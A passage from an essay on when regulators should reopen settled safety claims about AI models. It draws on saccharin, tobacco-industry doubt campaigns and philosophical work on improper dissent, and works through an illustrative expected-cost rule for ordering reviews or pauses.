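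Researchers later found that saccharin causes tumours in male rats through changes in their urine that do not occur in people. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, where it had been since 1981, and Congress repealed the warning label. Vallverdú describes the American dispute as ending by agreement and a kind of natural death, which seems to underrate the evidence about rats. That evidence was a good reason to remove saccharin from the list, but it does not explain why Congress waited so long.

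The rat study was a good reason to investigate, but the FDA went straight from an animal result to proposing a ban, without weighing the dose or what diabetics would lose. This was a mistake, though the law largely forced it. Congress prevented the ban but did not say what evidence would end the moratorium. Consumers therefore saw a cancer warning for more than two decades, including many years after studies of people had found little sign of danger.

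### Manufactured doubt

Some people keep a dispute open because the delay benefits them. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies responded to evidence in the 1950s that smoking causes cancer. The companies hired a public relations firm, paid for research into other causes of disease, and pressed journalists to report both sides. They did not have to prove that cigarettes were safe, because apparent doubt was enough to delay regulation. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway show that a few scientists who had worked with the tobacco industry later challenged the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

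The tobacco companies wanted to keep open the dispute over whether smoking was dangerous. An AI developer whose model has been accepted as safe would usually prefer the dispute over its safety to stay closed, so manufactured doubt about it is more likely to come from a competitor or a political opponent. But the developer could use the tobacco companies' methods against new evidence of danger by calling for one more study before anyone acts.

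A critic can also mislead by reporting results selectively. If a critic runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Publishing only that alarm would give a false impression, even though the test did produce it. Regulators can fairly ask critics to report all the tests they ran, as they should ask developers to report failed repairs.

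Can anyone identify improper dissent reliably enough to ignore it? Boaz Miller, whose tests for a trustworthy consensus courts could have applied to Bendectin, proposed three conditions in *When Is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021):

1. The dissent arises from a politically illegitimate process, such as a secret campaign by an industry to protect its sales.
2. It distributes the risks of error unjustly, for example by exposing the public to harm so that a company can avoid a cost.
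3. It demands much more evidence, or accepts much less, than the range that scientists in the field consider reasonable.

The tobacco campaign fits all three. The saccharin campaign is a harder case. Manufacturers formed the Calorie Control Council and bought full-page newspaper advertisements, so it may have looked like another industry manufacturing doubt. But they campaigned openly, many of the people who would bear the risk wanted to keep the product, and German regulators also found the evidence inadequate. The campaign turned out to be right about saccharin. It would probably have been judged acceptable under Miller's conditions, but a test based only on who was paying would have ruled it out.

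Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argued, in papers and then in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), against trying to single out bad dissent. They think no criterion identifies it reliably, and that trying to identify it can silence legitimate critics or make them afraid to speak. Scientists may then hide real disagreements, which gives the public a good reason to distrust them. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think people often reject a policy because of their values or their distrust of institutions, so suppressing dissent would not win them over.

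Miller offered his conditions partly in reply to this objection, but they do not fully answer it. The third condition depends on what most scientists in a field consider reasonable, and a field can be wrong about its own standards. In AI safety, the range of reasonable standards is also unsettled, since developers and outside evaluators disagree about how much testing is enough. A developer that applied these conditions to its critics could easily find reasons to dismiss those critics.

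A regulator can use the conditions to decide how closely to check an objection, but should not refuse to consider one because of who raised it. If a biased critic reports a reproducible way around a model's filters, the regulator can try it. If a critic only calls for more research, the regulator can ask what result would settle the matter. This approach works as long as checking an objection takes little effort.

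### Weighing the two mistakes

A regulator can compare the costs with a simple rule. Reopen the claim when

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, H the harm avoided by acting now, and C the cost of the review and of any interruption. H is smaller if a review is already due soon, because waiting for it would do less damage.

The regulator should apply the rule separately to reviewing a model and to pausing it, because a review costs much less. Suppose a critic raises a doubt about a model in general use. All the figures here are illustrative:

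- If the claim is false, the model causes $10 million of harm a month. The next scheduled review is ten months away.
- A review now costs $1 million and takes a month. It detects a false claim 80% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 2% of the time.
- A pause costs users $5 million a month.
- If the model fails the review, the developer pauses it for two months to repair it. The developer cannot repair the model sooner, because it does not yet know what is wrong.

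If the claim is false and the review detects this, the review prevents nine months of harm, worth $90 million, at the cost of a $10 million pause. A false alarm wastes $10 million. In millions of dollars, the expected benefit of a review is

0.8p × 80 − 0.02(1 − p) × 10 − 1.

This is positive when p is above about 1.9%. Pausing during the month of the review would prevent $10 million of harm if the claim is false and cost $5 million either way, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 50%.

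If the critic's evidence puts p at 5%, the regulator should leave the model in use and order a review, which has an expected benefit of about $2 million. If the model fails the review, p rises to about 68%, which justifies a pause. If it passes, p falls to about 1.1%, too low for another review to be worth its cost. The regulator can then close the dispute until someone produces new evidence.

On these figures, the NRC's reopening rule sets the wrong standard. To get a review, a critic has to show that a different result is likely, which is roughly the standard the example sets for a pause. Defenders of finality can reply that reviews cost more than this, particularly when the same few engineers have to do them all. If a review cost $20 million, it would be worthwhile only above about 31%. A regulator that wants to hear more doubts therefore has to make reviews cheaper, for example by quickly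 screening objections before a full review.

The rule also gives the wrong answer if the person applying it bears only some of the costs. Suppose the developer would pay for a tenth of the harm but lose the full $5 million a month from a pause. Pausing would save the developer at most $1 million a month, so it would never pause on financial grounds, even if it were certain the claim was false.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

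The difference between the two standards shrinks when the possible harm is extreme. Suppose a false claim would mean a 1% chance each month of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm would then be $10 billion a month. A $5 million pause would be worthwhile if the probability p that the claim is false were above 0.05%, so almost any serious doubt would justify pausing immediately.

Ending the pause would be difficult. In the example, one clean review leaves p at 1.1%, more than 20 times too high. The model would have to pass three such reviews, and even three would be enough only if the reviews missed faults for unrelated reasons.

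Nobody can estimate very small probabilities well. A critic could claim a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion, and an expected-cost rule would count that as a $100 million loss. If the regulator accepted such figures without support, anyone could force a review or a pause by imagining a bad enough outcome. The regulator can reasonably ask for a specific account of how the disaster could happen and some evidence that the model could bring it about. But a strict requirement for evidence would exclude dangers that produce none until it is too late to prevent them.

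Comparing expected losses also leaves out the value of being able to change course. A company can usually restore a paused model, but nobody can undo a mass-casualty attack or recall published weights. A regulator that expects to learn more soon therefore has a reason to pause somewhat earlier than it would under the rule. That reason is weaker if the pause would be hard to reverse, as the restrictions on rosiglitazone were for its manufacturer, or if users would switch to a more dangerous model.
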